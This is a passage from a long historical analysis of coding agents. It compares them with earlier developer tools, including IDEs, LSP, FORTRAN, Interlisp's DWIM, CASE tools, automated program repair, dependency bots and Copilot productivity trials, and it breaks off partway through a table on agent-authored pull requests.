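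OpenAI bundled Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions. Eisenmann and colleagues use the term "weak substitutes" for products that have the same broad purpose but meet different needs, as a chatbot and a coding agent do. They expect a bundle of weak substitutes to succeed mainly when making both products together saves a lot of money. The saving is probably large here, because one model can serve both the chatbot and the agent.

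But bundling often fails to displace the target. Eisenmann and colleagues list 42 attempts, and by their judgement the attacker largely or fully displaced the target in only 4. In 30 it entered the market while the target kept its position, and the other 8 failed or were going badly. They chose the cases to develop the theory, so the counts don't give reliable odds. But the low number of displacements is striking because the cases came from business articles and teaching cases, which favour dramatic events.

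Cursor's record is also mixed. The share of developers using it at work had fallen by mid-2026, but its revenue grew several times over in the months before its sale. Envelopment may also be weaker in this market, because a coding agent doesn't become much more useful when other people adopt it, apart from the extensions they share. Many developers use two products, which makes it harder for any bundle to shut a rival out.

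Eisenmann and colleagues add that a target with the right skills can retaliate by entering the attacker's market, as FedEx and UPS did when they entered each other's markets in air and ground shipping. Tool makers that build their own models are partly doing the same. Cognition can reduce what it pays Anthropic this way, but it doesn't sell a general chatbot that would threaten Claude.

### How the IDE came together

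Programmers have seen their tools converge before. Around 1980, a programmer working on a small computer typically used a separate program for each step. She wrote the code in an editor, then closed it and started a compiler, which translates the code into instructions the machine can run. If the compiler reported an error on line 212, she had to reopen the editor and find that line. To look for a mistake in the running program, she needed a third tool, the debugger.

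Borland's Turbo Pascal, released in November 1983 for $49.95, combined the editor and the compiler in one program. When compilation failed, it returned the programmer to the editor with the cursor at the error. Earlier systems, including Softlab's Maestro I in the 1970s, had also integrated these tools, but Turbo Pascal was fast and cheap enough for a mass market. Microsoft's QuickC added a built-in debugger in 1987, and Turbo Pascal had one by August 1988. An editor, compiler and debugger have been standard in IDEs ever since.

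Large products for professional programmers converged next. Microsoft sold its separate language tools together as Visual Studio in 1997 and moved most of them into one window in 2002. NetBeans began as a student project in Prague in 1996. Sun Microsystems bought it in 1999 and made it open source the next year. IBM released Eclipse as open source in November 2001.

Visual Studio, NetBeans and Eclipse came from different companies and were built on different code, but by the mid-2000s all three had a file tree at the side, tabs of code in the centre, and errors and program output at the bottom. They also suggested names as the programmer typed, accepted extensions from other firms, and offered refactoring. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, for example by renaming a function everywhere it is used. JetBrains had made refactoring a main attraction of IntelliJ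 IDEA in January 2001, and Visual Studio added it for the C# language in late 2005.

Prices changed more than the interfaces did. NetBeans and Eclipse were free because Sun and IBM expected to earn money from other products that programmers would use with them. Borland relied much more on income from the tools themselves, and it sold its developer tools business in 2008. JetBrains kept charging for IntelliJ IDEA and survived by offering deeper code analysis than the free tools did. Its success illustrates d'Aspremont and colleagues' point, since a seller that can't win on price has good reason to make its product different from its rivals'.

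### Language support becomes a shared part

IDE makers still had to repeat a great deal of work. To suggest names or find a function's definition, an editor needs detailed information about the programming language. Each maker built this information into its editor separately for every language it supported.

Microsoft released a preview of VS Code in April 2015. In June 2016, it announced the Language Server Protocol (LSP) with Red Hat and Codenvy. LSP moves the analysis of code in a given language out of the editor and into a separate program called a language server. When a programmer asks where a function is defined, the editor sends the server the file's name and the cursor's position. The server returns the file and line of the definition, and the editor opens it. The editor doesn't need to analyze the code itself, and any other editor that supports LSP can use the same server.

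MCP later applied the same idea to agents and outside services, and its designers name LSP as an inspiration.

LSP made good language support available to editors whose developers could never have written it themselves. It also allowed a component to succeed independently of the product it came from. The main Java server for VS Code uses code from Eclipse, so a programmer who leaves Eclipse for VS Code may still rely on Eclipse's analysis of her program. OpenHands similarly uses Claude Code through ACP.

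VS Code then became the dominant editor. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of respondents using it rose from 35% in 2018 to 71% in 2021. Visual Studio and JetBrains' products kept large groups of users, many of whom also used VS Code. JetBrains kept using its own language analysis and opened its paid IDEs to LSP extensions only in 2023. A shared protocol and a dominant editor thus left room for a profitable competitor that had built its business on better language analysis.

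### Decades compared with months

Coding agents have gone through comparable steps much faster. The table measures each step from a product's or feature's first public release.

| Step | IDEs | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| One product combines three main parts | Turbo Pascal: editor and compiler, then debugger, in 4 years 9 months | Claude Code: terminal, editor and cloud in 8 months |
| A feature reaches a slow major rival | Refactoring, from IntelliJ IDEA to Visual Studio: about 4 years 10 months | Terminal agent, from Claude Code to Kiro: 9 months |
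| A new product reaches over a third of surveyed developers | VS Code: 2 years 9 months | Claude Code: at most 17 months |
| A common protocol appears | LSP: over 32 years after Turbo Pascal | MCP: 3 months before Claude Code |

By the first three measures, coding agents were between about two and seven times as fast as IDEs. The result depends on which features are compared. For example, cloud agents took 21 months to spread from Devin to Kiro, less than three times as fast as refactoring spread. The adoption figures also come from different surveys, Stack Overflow's for VS Code and JetBrains' for Claude Code.

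Some of the speed has little to do with coding agents themselves. Borland sold its software on disks, and customers might wait a year or more for the next version, while Anthropic can release an update online the day it is ready. Coding agent makers also inherited the results of the earlier convergence. Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro started with VS Code's finished layout, its extensions and LSP. Agents can also help write agents, as Codex did for Valente's Ark, though nobody has measured how much this shortens the gap between rivals.

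The comparison between IDEs and coding agents holds best for the interface and the protocols. In both cases, products from different firms adopted the same screen layout, and a protocol replaced repeated work with a shared component. The comparison is weaker for the work itself. An IDE helps a programmer who is writing the code, so two IDEs with the same features give her much the same result. But two coding agents with identical menus can return different changes for the same request.

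The IDE precedent also fails for supply. A company that bought a compiler in 1990 could keep using it if the seller became a competitor, whereas a tool maker that rents Claude or GPT can lose access, as Windsurf did within a week. Each additional user of a free IDE costs its maker almost nothing, which is how Eclipse and VS Code could bring the price of a good editor to zero. But a coding agent uses computing power on every task, so even if the harnesses become free and identical, someone still has to pay for the model. The firms that can run models most cheaply therefore have an advantage that no IDE maker had.

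## Automatic programming, programmer's assistants and CASE, 1950s to 1990s

IDEs made code easier to write, but since the 1940s people have also tried to make machines write it, a goal they called automatic programming for much of that time. Some of their systems accepted instructions in near-English, fixed mistakes while a program was running, or produced whole programs from a short description, so much of what coding agents do has a precedent.

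### When a compiler counted as automatic programming

Early programmers fed programs into computers on paper tape and punched the holes themselves. In 1985, the software engineer David Parnas recalled a 1940s paper by Saul Gorn that asked whether automatic programming was feasible. Gorn meant a system in which the programmer typed a short code such as CLA and the machine punched the right holes. Today we would call that an assembler. By the mid-1950s, "automatic programming" also covered compilers.

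The best-documented hopes were for FORTRAN, a language for scientific calculation that IBM (1954) proposed for its 704 computer. IBM estimated that coding and debugging made up more than half the cost of solving a problem by computer, counting staff and machine time. Because FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging", IBM expected the same problem to cost less than half as much. It also expected that after an hour's course, an average programmer could understand a procedure written in FORTRAN.

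The finished FORTRAN system took two and a half years and 18 person-years of work. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes one job done with it. After a one-day course, a programmer wrote the job in four hours as 47 statements, which the IBM 704 turned into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The output was wrong, but he traced the error to one of his own statements, rewrote it, and got the right answer. He thought coding the job by hand might have taken three days (about six times as long, assuming eight-hour days), plus an unknown time for debugging. Backus and colleagues warned that a single example of a system's use, chosen by its developers, is seldom a good measure of the system.

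FORTRAN cut coding roughly as much as IBM had hoped, but it did not eliminate debugging. A programmer looking for a mistake still had to search 47 statements, instead of 1,000 instructions. The compiler also automated some decisions, such as calculating B/2 only once when it appeared twice in a formula. Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, considered FORTRAN arguably a greater step than anything in the next 35 years.

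Parnas disputed that automatic programming could produce reliable software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence project. He concluded that the term had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the programmer had at the time. He reasoned that writing a specification is programming if it describes the steps of a solution, and that the resulting program is usually far too slow if it leaves them out. People also make mistakes in specifications, as they do in code.

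His remark only partly fits coding agents. English is a higher-level language than Python, and someone who writes three pages of exact instructions for an agent is doing much the same work as a programmer. But someone who writes "fix the failing test" specifies neither the fault nor the steps to fix it, so the agent has to work out both from the project. The rules of FORTRAN also gave each statement one meaning, whereas an agent can interpret the same sentence differently from one run to the next.

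### Teitelman's assistant

*Automated programmering* (Teitelman, 1972) describes a "programmer's assistant" that automated chores such as repeating a test, undoing a change or correcting a typing error, but left people to write the programs. Warren Teitelman built the assistant into a version of the language Lisp that later became Interlisp. Users typed requests to Lisp as usual, but each request passed through the assistant, which kept a list of what the user had typed and what had happened as a result.

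That list let users undo earlier requests. In one of Teitelman's examples, a user removes a property from every item in a list called ELTS, then realises that the right list was ELEMENTS. The user types UNDO, then a command to repeat the request with ELEMENTS in place of ELTS. UNDO works here because Lisp saved the old contents of each item before changing it. The user can also undo only that request and keep any work done since. Some coding agents, such as Pi, still don't restore a project's files in this way.

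The assistant's best-known part was DWIM, short for "do what I mean". *Background and Acknowledgements*, a history in the Interlisp manual, dates it to 1968. When a running program stopped at a name that Lisp did not recognise, DWIM looked for a likely correction, made it and let the program continue. The manual's chapter on the feature, *DWIM*, gives the example of a user who makes five mistakes in defining a function to calculate factorials. The user misspells two names, adds an extra bracket, and types an 8 and a 9 instead of brackets by forgetting to hold down the shift key. When the user asks for the factorial of 3, the program stops at each mistake, DWIM fixes it, and the program eventually prints 6. The fixes also correct the function's definition.

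DWIM had a cautious mode, which asked before each correction, and a trusting mode, which made most corrections without asking. In cautious mode, it usually went ahead if the user didn't answer within a set time. Coding agents now offer a similar choice between approving each action and letting the agent act without approval. An earlier system by Teitelman, described in *Toward a Programming Laboratory*, responded to errors in a running program according to instructions the user had given beforehand, similar to a hook in a coding agent today.

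Of the early tools, DWIM came closest to a coding agent's loop, since it ran code, reacted to the error, changed the code and carried on. But it handled only mistakes that another Lisp programmer could correct without knowing what the program was for. In the pagination example, the faulty line `start = page * size` contains no unknown name, so it would have run without triggering DWIM. The manual argues that a wrong correction did no harm, because the program had already stopped and the user would have had to step in anyway, but that argument doesn't apply to an agent that edits working code.

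### A repair report from the Programmer's Apprentice

Charles Rich and Richard Waters wanted a machine to help with the program itself. Their project at MIT, the Programmer's Apprentice, started from the observation that experienced programmers combine familiar patterns and rarely think in single instructions. Rich and Waters called these patterns clichés. Each had a fixed skeleton, gaps to fill (called roles) and constraints on what could fill them.

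One part of the project, KBEmacs, added clichés to an ordinary text editor. It kept two versions of each program, the text on the screen and a diagram of how data and control moved through the program. A change to either updated the other. In the demonstration Rich and Waters describe, a programmer who wants a report of all the repairs to a piece of equipment gives five commands in simplified English.

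| What the programmer asked for | What KBEmacs added |
|---|---|
| A simple report procedure with a given name | The skeleton: open a file, print a title page, go through the items, start new pages |
| Units and their repairs as the items | A loop that reads a unit's first repair record, then follows the link to each later one |
| A unit chosen by the user | A prompt that repeats until someone enters a valid unit |
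| A title containing the unit's number | The text for the title page and the top of each later page |
| No summary | Nothing; it removed the closing section |

The result was 55 lines of Ada. Constraints determined several details. For example, the cliché set the last line at which a new item could start on a page to 66 minus the lines needed for one item and for the summary. Each repair took two lines and there was no longer a summary, so KBEmacs wrote 64. If the programmer had later given each repair a third line, the number would have changed to 63.

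The session resembles work with a coding agent in some ways. The programmer gave short orders, the machine edited real source code, and the programmer could still change any line by hand. But the programmer had to know the solution and name its parts. "Chain enumeration" and "query user for key" were entries in the library, and a request for something outside the library would have failed. KBEmacs worked on one program in the editor and stopped after each command. It didn't compile or run the report program, so the programmer had to check whether the right repairs appeared.

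A second demonstration, the Requirements Apprentice, checked the request before anyone wrote code. An analyst described a database for a university library and said that each ISBN identified one book. The analyst then defined one operation that removed a book from the shelves and another that removed all the books with a given ISBN. The program reported that the two operations were identical, since only one book could have that ISBN. The analyst had confused a title with a copy, a mistake that was also in the published test problem. Coding agents can raise such questions too, but the Requirements Apprentice derived the conflict by logic and could list its premises. There were more than twenty, and they were hard to read.

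### Rewriting a specification for the Air Force

The US Air Force wanted to generate software for weapons and command systems from formal specifications. It commissioned a report, published in 1983, that proposed a Knowledge-Based Software Assistant. Developers would describe what a system should do in a language close to formal logic, and rules would rewrite the description step by step until it became efficient code. A shared database would record every step, so that when the specification changed, developers could replay the steps instead of patching the code.

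Rich and Waters illustrate this kind of rewriting with a program that finds the value of a number written in base 8. The specification multiplies each digit by a power of eight and adds the results, so the digits 1, 2 and 4 give 64 + 16 + 4 = 84. The first rules turn this into two loops, one that builds a list of products and one that adds them. Another rule merges the loops. The last applies Horner's rule, which replaces the powers of eight with a running total that starts at 1, becomes 1 × 8 + 2 = 10, and then becomes 10 × 8 + 4 = 84. The final loop is short and fast, and it must give the same answer as the specification because each rule preserves the program's meaning.

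Choosing which rule to apply is difficult because many apply at every step, and a choice that looks sensible can block a better one later. For instance, moving the digit count out of the loop would have saved some work but prevented the use of Horner's rule. These systems therefore needed advice from the user or had to be limited to a few rules. In 1992, Rich and Waters wrote that the versions that took advice were not yet in use outside the laboratory.

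Researchers in the Air Force programme also tried to extract specifications from ordinary written documents, but concluded that natural language was too ambiguous. They had more success producing readable reports from a formal specification. From 1991 they tested prototypes on medium-sized and large projects, but gave up their plan to build one new system for all of software development. Instead, they turned to adding their methods to tools that companies already used, the most prominent of which were CASE tools.

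### Code from diagrams

CASE stands for computer-aided software engineering. Its customers were mostly large organisations that needed business systems, and users mainly entered their designs as diagrams. For example, an analyst might draw a box for customers and a box for orders, joined by a line meaning that one customer can have many orders. A CASE tool can turn the boxes into two database tables and add a customer number to each order. From a drawing of the order screen, it can generate code that reads the fields, checks that the customer exists and saves the order. But the drawing can't show that customers with unpaid bills aren't allowed to order, so the analyst writes that rule in the tool's own structured language, and the generator translates it into a language such as COBOL.

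Early products tended to cover half of this process. Index Technology's Excelerator helped people draw and check designs but produced no executable code, while program generators produced COBOL but offered less help with design. Vendors then combined the two kinds of tool in products built around a repository, a database that held every diagram, definition and program. By about 1990, IBM, Digital Equipment and Andersen Consulting were promoting such products. IBM's plan, AD/Cycle, included design tools from three other firms. At the start of 1990, *PC Magazine* counted more than 100 companies with nearly 200 CASE tools, several times as many products as any published count of coding agents.

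The large vendors had settled on much the same integrated product but not on common file formats or notation. A team that changed vendors often had to redraw its diagrams, because rival design methods used different symbols and rules. The industry did not adopt a common notation for object-oriented designs, UML, until 1997. By then the market for the big integrated products had declined along with the mainframes they served. Computer Associates ended up with many of the leading products. Coding agents got shared protocols such as MCP much earlier in their history.

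### Bought and left unused

CASE also shows that vendors can agree on a design that customers do not want to use. The software researcher Chris Kemerer reported in 1992 that a year after organisations introduced CASE tools, 70% were unused, 25% were used by only one group, and 5% were widely used but below capacity. Kemerer attributed this to the learning curve. A team works more slowly while it learns a complicated tool, so a manager who judges the tool by its first project may drop it before the benefits arrive.

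Juhani Iivari surveyed developers in Finland and published an article in 1996 on why CASE tools went unused. Use was higher where management supported the tools and where developers saw a clear advantage over their existing methods. It was lower where developers were free to choose, which suggests that many didn't think the tools were worth the trouble.

Older and simpler products had done better, according to rough estimates by Rich and Waters.

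| Type of tool | Sites using it, about 1992 | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-generation languages (very concise languages for business programs) | Perhaps 10,000 | Slow programs; awkward to combine with existing applications |
| Program generators | About 1,000 | Narrow range; awkward to combine with existing code |
| High-level design tools | Several thousand | Poor links to other tools; users still wrote the code |
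| Prototyping languages close to formal specification | Probably under 100 | Slow programs; few organisations built prototypes this way |

Rich and Waters called database query systems perhaps the greatest commercial success of automatic programming. These systems let office workers produce reports without a programmer, but could do little else. More general tools required users to know more about programming.

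So far, coding agents have not gone unused as CASE tools did. Most professional developers in JetBrains' 2026 survey used one every week. However, JetBrains counted people who used any agent, while Kemerer counted tools that organisations had introduced, so a company could still be paying for an agent that its staff ignore in favour of another. Trying an agent also takes much less effort than trying a CASE tool did. A developer can install one in minutes, ask it about an existing project, and go back to working by hand the same afternoon.

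### The part that would remain

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system, argued in 1986 that no single advance would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. He divided programming into essential work, which is deciding exactly what the software must do and how its pieces fit together, and accidental work, which comes from the tools, such as expressing the design in a particular language. If a team spends 60% of its time on accidental work, a tool that eliminates it would make the team two and a half times as fast. A tenfold gain would require accidental work to take up at least 90% of the time, and Brooks thought that earlier inventions, including high-level languages, had already reduced it below that level.

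Brooks largely followed Parnas on automatic programming. The technique worked for problems such as sorting, where a few numbers describe the task and experts know which method suits which case. He saw little chance of extending it to ordinary software, where nobody has such a list of cases and solutions.

In *Automatic Programming*, Rich and Waters (1988), who were trying to build such systems themselves, criticized what people expected of them. They summed up these expectations as a "cocktail party" description, in which a user writes a brief requirement, a machine produces an efficient program, and nobody programs any more. They listed five myths behind it (six in their 1992 version), the most important being that a requirement can be complete. Someone who orders software for a cash machine can easily say that a customer inserts a card, enters a password and chooses an amount. But that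 leaves open where the machine checks the password, who at the bank could steal it, and what happens if the line fails after the machine has paid out but before the bank has recorded the withdrawal. Nobody can list everything, so the user has to rely on the programmer, or the program, to make sensible assumptions.

Rich and Waters therefore expected programming to become a conversation between the user and the system. Users would see a first version, realise that they wanted something else and change the request, so testing and maintenance would still be necessary. People who wrote such requests would in effect become programmers, as many spreadsheet users had. If software became cheaper to write, customers would order larger systems, which would still need teams to manage them.

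Brooks's arithmetic limits only tools that don't help with the essential part of programming. A coding agent can do more than express someone else's decisions in code. It can propose a design or work out which of two lines causes a fault. Incomplete requests are a harder problem. Ark's patch for the online shop, for example, failed on a case that the visible tests didn't cover. A better model might have guessed the right behaviour, but some choices depend on what the shop's owner wants, which can't be worked out through programming skill alone.

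### The six criteria, generation by generation

The table applies the criteria for comparing tools across the decades. The Interlisp column covers Teitelman's assistant and DWIM, and the Air Force column describes the programme's aims more than its prototypes.

| | FORTRAN | Interlisp | Programmer's Apprentice | Air Force assistant | CASE | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the request | Formulas and loops | Short commands | Simplified English, using library terms | Formal specification | Diagrams, screen layouts, written rules | Ordinary sentences |
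| Range of tasks | Numerical programs | Typing errors, repeats, reversals | Whatever the library's patterns covered | General in aim | Mostly business systems | Most kinds of software work |
| Ability to act on the project | Produced a new program | Changed functions as they ran | Edited one program's text | Rewrote a specification as code | Generated code and databases | Edit any file and run commands |
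| Checking of its own work | Rejected invalid statements | Noticed unknown names | Found contradictions in requirements | Relied on rules that preserve meaning | Checked diagrams for consistency | Run tests and respond to failures |
| Length of unsupervised work | One translation | One correction at a time | One command | A series of rules, with advice | One round of generation | Up to hundreds of tool calls |
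| Who answers for the result | The programmer | The programmer | The programmer or analyst | The developers | The development team | Whoever accepts the change |

The last row barely changes in seventy years. No early system matched a coding agent in every other row, but nearly every ability had appeared in at least one of them. FORTRAN and CASE tools generated whole programs. Teitelman's users could delegate chores to an assistant, approve its changes and undo them. The Air Force's researchers wanted developers to state a goal and leave the steps to the machine.

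None of these systems could take an ordinary sentence about a project it had no prepared knowledge of and work out what to change. If a program ran but did the wrong thing, none of them could use evidence of the error to revise the program until it was right. FORTRAN's first users had to look for the cause of a wrong answer themselves. A coding agent can often find the cause, but not always, and the user may have to discover when it hasn't.

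### An old promise and new conditions

In 1954, IBM expected to eliminate most coding and debugging, and sellers of CASE tools made similar promises in the 1980s. Each time, part of the work disappeared and programmers did the rest in a more abstract form. A sceptic could argue from this history that people who now expect a short request to replace programming are repeating the cocktail party description almost word for word. Aalto University's *Automated Software Engineering*, part of a course on language models, quotes that description as a myth.

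Several of the reasons the earlier tools failed no longer hold. Rich and Waters wrote that conversation in natural language was far beyond the artificial intelligence of their time, so users had to learn a notation. Language models have removed that barrier. Researchers had to write the Programmer's Apprentice's library of patterns by hand, while a model learns patterns from vast amounts of existing code. Fourth-generation languages and program generators worked badly with older applications, but a coding agent can edit their existing files.

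Recording the reasons behind a design has also become easier. The Programmer's Apprentice was meant to preserve these reasons so that later programmers would not undo design decisions by accident. *Towards a Programmer's Apprentice Again*, a 2015 proposal to revive the project, admits that writing them down was often thankless and interrupted the programmer's work. An agent can draft such notes as it works, but someone still has to check that the stated reasons are the real ones.

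The reply doesn't answer the sceptic's point about requirements, because requests are as incomplete now as they were in 1988. It also omits an advantage of the older tools. A FORTRAN compiler translated the same statements the same way every time, and the Air Force's rules were supposed to guarantee that the code matched the specification. A coding agent accepts a much vaguer request but gives no such guarantee, so its user has more reason to test the result than a FORTRAN programmer had to inspect the instructions the compiler produced.

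## Repair programs, software bots and code completion, 2000s to 2023

By the late 2010s, programs without language models were fixing bugs and opening pull requests in real projects. They were more like coding agents than CASE tools or the Programmer's Apprentice were, because they changed code other people had written and used that code's tests to check the result. Code completion developed separately, inside editors.

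### How GenProg searched for a fix

Automated program repair searches for a code change that makes a failing test pass. GenProg, a research tool for C programs, did this by imitating evolution. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) describes GenProg's largest trial.

GenProg first finds suspicious statements by running all the tests and recording which statements each one executes. A statement that only failing tests reach gets a weight of 1, one that passing tests also reach gets 0.1, and one that no test reaches gets 0. GenProg then creates a batch of random patches. For each edit, it picks a statement at random, favoring those with higher weights, and deletes it, replaces it or inserts another statement before it. The new statements are always copied from elsewhere in the same program.

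Next, GenProg runs each patched program on the failing tests and a sample of the others. A patch scores points for every test it passes, and the tests that originally failed count double. GenProg then swaps edits between the best patches, adds new random ones, and repeats the cycle until a patch passes every test or time runs out.

GenProg could produce a wrong fix for the pagination example, where the faulty lines are `start = page * size` and `end = (page + 1) * size`. If the correct lines appear nowhere else in the shop's code, GenProg can't write them. But suppose the function sets `start` to 0 before the first faulty line, and the code for the home page contains `end = size`. GenProg could delete the first faulty line and replace the second with `end = size`. The test would pass because it fetches only page 1, but every other page would also show the first ten products.

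GenProg would also have had to find both edits by luck. The test still fails with only one of them, so finding one would not have improved the score. A coding agent has more information because it reads the error message. In the example, the message about twenty products instead of ten pointed to the second line.

Le Goues and colleagues tried GenProg on 105 defects from eight open-source programs totaling 5.1 million lines of code, and reported repairs for 55. The runs cost $403 in computing time, or $7.32 per repair. Successful runs took 96 minutes on average, and unsuccessful runs took 11.2 hours.

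### The 2015 re-analysis

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) downloaded the patches and reran the tests. Most of GenProg's patches were not even "plausible", the term researchers use for a patch that passes all the tests.

| Standard | Patches | Defects with at least one such patch |
|---|---|---|
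| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 of 105 |
| Pass the tests when run properly | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

Faulty test software had hidden the failures. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, not that the image it produced was correct. For the programming language PHP, GenProg ran the test script with the patched copy of PHP, so a patch that broke PHP could also break the script in a way that counted as a pass.

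Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as removing a single piece of functionality. One set deleted a faulty safety check in libtiff, restoring a vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a program that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, slightly more than GenProg on both counts. When they reran GenProg with better tests, it found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests to catch those, it found none.

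The re-analysis is strong evidence against GenProg's results but not against automated repair in general. A later program, Prophet, found correct patches for 14 of the same defects. It had learned from past human fixes which kinds of change tend to be right. Language models now do a more developed version of this with far more code.

A language model's patch can still pass the tests without being correct. In *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025), two researchers inspected every patch that passed the tests before counting it as correct. Ark's patch for the online shop, which passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, had the same fault as most of GenProg's 110 patches.

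### Repair bots in live projects

GenProg's trial used bugs that people had already fixed. *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to fix new bugs before the developers did. The bot, Repairnator, monitored open-source Java projects for failing tests, reproduced each failure and ran several repair programs on it. If one of them found a patch, a member of the Repairnator team checked it briefly and sent it to the project as a pull request.

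The requests came from Luc Esape, a fictitious junior engineer with a profile picture. The researchers invented him because earlier work suggested that people accept a contribution less readily from a bot than from a person, even if the two contributions are identical. They disclosed this afterwards. The disguise made the test of the patches fairer, but maintainers took part in an experiment without knowing it. The results also don't show how they would have treated an openly labelled bot.

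In January 2018 a developer merged one of Luc's patches less than two hours after the build had failed. Over six months Repairnator processed 6,173 failures and proposed 12 patches, of which developers merged five, or about one for every 1,200 failures. Developers either didn't reply to the other seven or asked for further changes, which Repairnator couldn't make. Urli and Seinturier (2018) report similar results for its earlier work in *How to Design a Program Repair Bot?*, with patches for 15 bugs from 11,523 test failures.

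Facebook's testing tool, Sapienz, was producing hundreds of crash reports a month for the company's own apps, and engineers fixed about three-quarters of them. In August 2018 Facebook began testing SapFix, which proposed fixes for some of the crashes Sapienz found. SapFix could undo the change that had caused the crash, apply a template taken from past human fixes, or try small edits much as GenProg did. It then ran tests and sent the patch to an engineer for approval.

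Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* reports that reviewers had accepted some of the patches. It also calls this, to the company's knowledge, the first machine-generated fix with automated testing in a codebase of Facebook's scale. Repairnator's first patch had gone into a smaller project seven months earlier, so the claim depends on the qualification about scale. The announcement is evidence that the method could work at a large company, but not of how often it did.

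### Dependency bots and large automated changes

Most software bots had the simpler job of updating the outside libraries a project depends on, which typically number in the dozens. When a new version of a library appears, a dependency bot changes the version number in the project's files and opens a pull request, and the project's tests then show whether anything broke. *Dependency management bots in open-source systems* examined 54 automated tools and found that only ten met a strict definition of a bot, and that nine of those managed dependencies.

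Mirhosseini and Parnin's *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (2017) studied Greenkeeper, an early bot that opened pull requests to update dependencies. Projects that used it upgraded 1.6 times as often as projects without such a tool, but they merged only 32% of its pull requests. Developers grew tired of the notifications and worried that an update would break their code, and 24% of builds did fail after a version change. *There's no Such Thing as a Free Lunch* (2023) later found that Greenkeeper had opened half of all the issues in the projects that used it, many of them false alarms.

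Dependabot, a rival bot first released in 2017, did better than Greenkeeper. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) reports merge rates of 70–76% across 1,823 projects. The study covers only projects that had already merged at least ten of the bot's requests. This leaves out projects that gave up on it early, so the gap with Greenkeeper is probably smaller than it looks. Even in this group, 11.3% of projects had dropped Dependabot for an alternative.

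Dependency bots made machine-written pull requests ordinary years before coding agents existed. GitHub's *One million Dependabot pull requests merged* reported that total in July 2019.

Large companies automated bigger changes. To replace an old function that thousands of files use, a Google engineer can write a rule that finds and rewrites every call. A tool called Rosie then splits the result into small patches, tests each one, sends it to the people responsible for that code and commits it once they approve. Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg of Google wrote in 2016 that people committed about 16,000 changes to the company's main codebase on a typical workday and automated systems committed another 24,000. Automated systems were therefore making most of the changes there before any coding agent existed, although people had decided in advance what each kind of change would be.

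### From IntelliSense to Copilot

Microsoft introduced IntelliSense in 1996. When a programmer types the name of an object and a dot, it lists the functions that could come next, so she doesn't have to look them up. The list comes from the rules of the language and the code in the project, so every entry is valid, but early versions couldn't predict which one she wanted. In 2018 Microsoft added IntelliCode, which was trained on open-source projects. It put the entries that programmers usually choose at the top of the list. The following year TabNine used a language model to suggest longer stretches of code.

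In 2021, GitHub Copilot went further by suggesting a whole function when a programmer wrote a comment such as "return the products on this page". It used OpenAI's Codex model, which shares only its name with today's Codex agent. In OpenAI's test of 164 short programming problems, a version of the model solved 28.8% on the first attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 70.2% of the problems.

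Reaching the second figure requires a way to pick out the right attempt, which Copilot lacked. It didn't run its suggestions, so the programmer had to notice the wrong ones. Repair programs could test thousands of candidate fixes but were bad at producing them. Coding agents combine a model that writes likely code with a loop that runs it.

### Why two trials of AI assistance disagree

Two well-known experiments on whether these tools save time had opposite results. Sida Peng and colleagues, some of them from GitHub and Microsoft, published the first in 2023. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published the second in 2025 and a follow-up in early 2026.

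| Trial | Participants | Work | AI tools | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 95 freelance programmers | Write a small web server in JavaScript from nothing | Copilot's code completion | 56% less |
| METR, 2025 | 16 experienced open-source developers | 246 real tasks in projects they knew well | Mostly Cursor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 19% more |
| METR follow-up, returning developers | Some of the same developers | Real tasks in their own projects | Newer tools, from August 2025 | 18% less (interval: 38% less to 9% more) |
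| METR follow-up, new recruits | Other open-source developers | Real tasks in their own projects | Newer tools, from August 2025 | 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more) |

The first two rows measure different kinds of work, so they don't show that AI tools got worse between 2023 and 2025. Peng and colleagues asked participants to write a small web server, a standard exercise with thousands of published examples, and it didn't have to fit into existing code. METR's developers had worked on their projects for years and often knew what to change before they began, which left the AI less time to save. They also had to meet their projects' standards for style and documentation, while Peng and colleagues stopped timing when the server passed a set of tests. The results might have been quite different if METR had tested freelancers or if Peng and colleagues had tested maintainers.

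The developers in METR's first trial also misjudged the effect. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them are therefore poor evidence.

A larger experiment on code completion covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another big company. Those with access to Copilot completed about 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. This is consistent with familiarity with the code explaining part of the difference between the first two trials, though this experiment measured the number of tasks completed, not the time each one took.

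METR's follow-up suggests that newer tools helped more, but the confidence intervals for both of its estimates include zero. METR also warned that the estimates probably understate the benefit, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Trials like this become harder to run as agents become more useful, because they need some people to work without agents.

### Agents beside bots and people

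Pull requests allow a more direct comparison, since agents, older bots and people all submit them to the same projects. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) analysed 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 that involved infrastructure code, the files that describe the servers, networks and access rights a system needs. They classified agents' work as "disclosed" if an agent's account or label made it obvious, and "silent" if it appeared under a developer's name and only the commits showed traces of an agent.

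| Who made the change | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Merged | Create new infrastructure | Upgrade a version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 199,343 | 71 | 78.9% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
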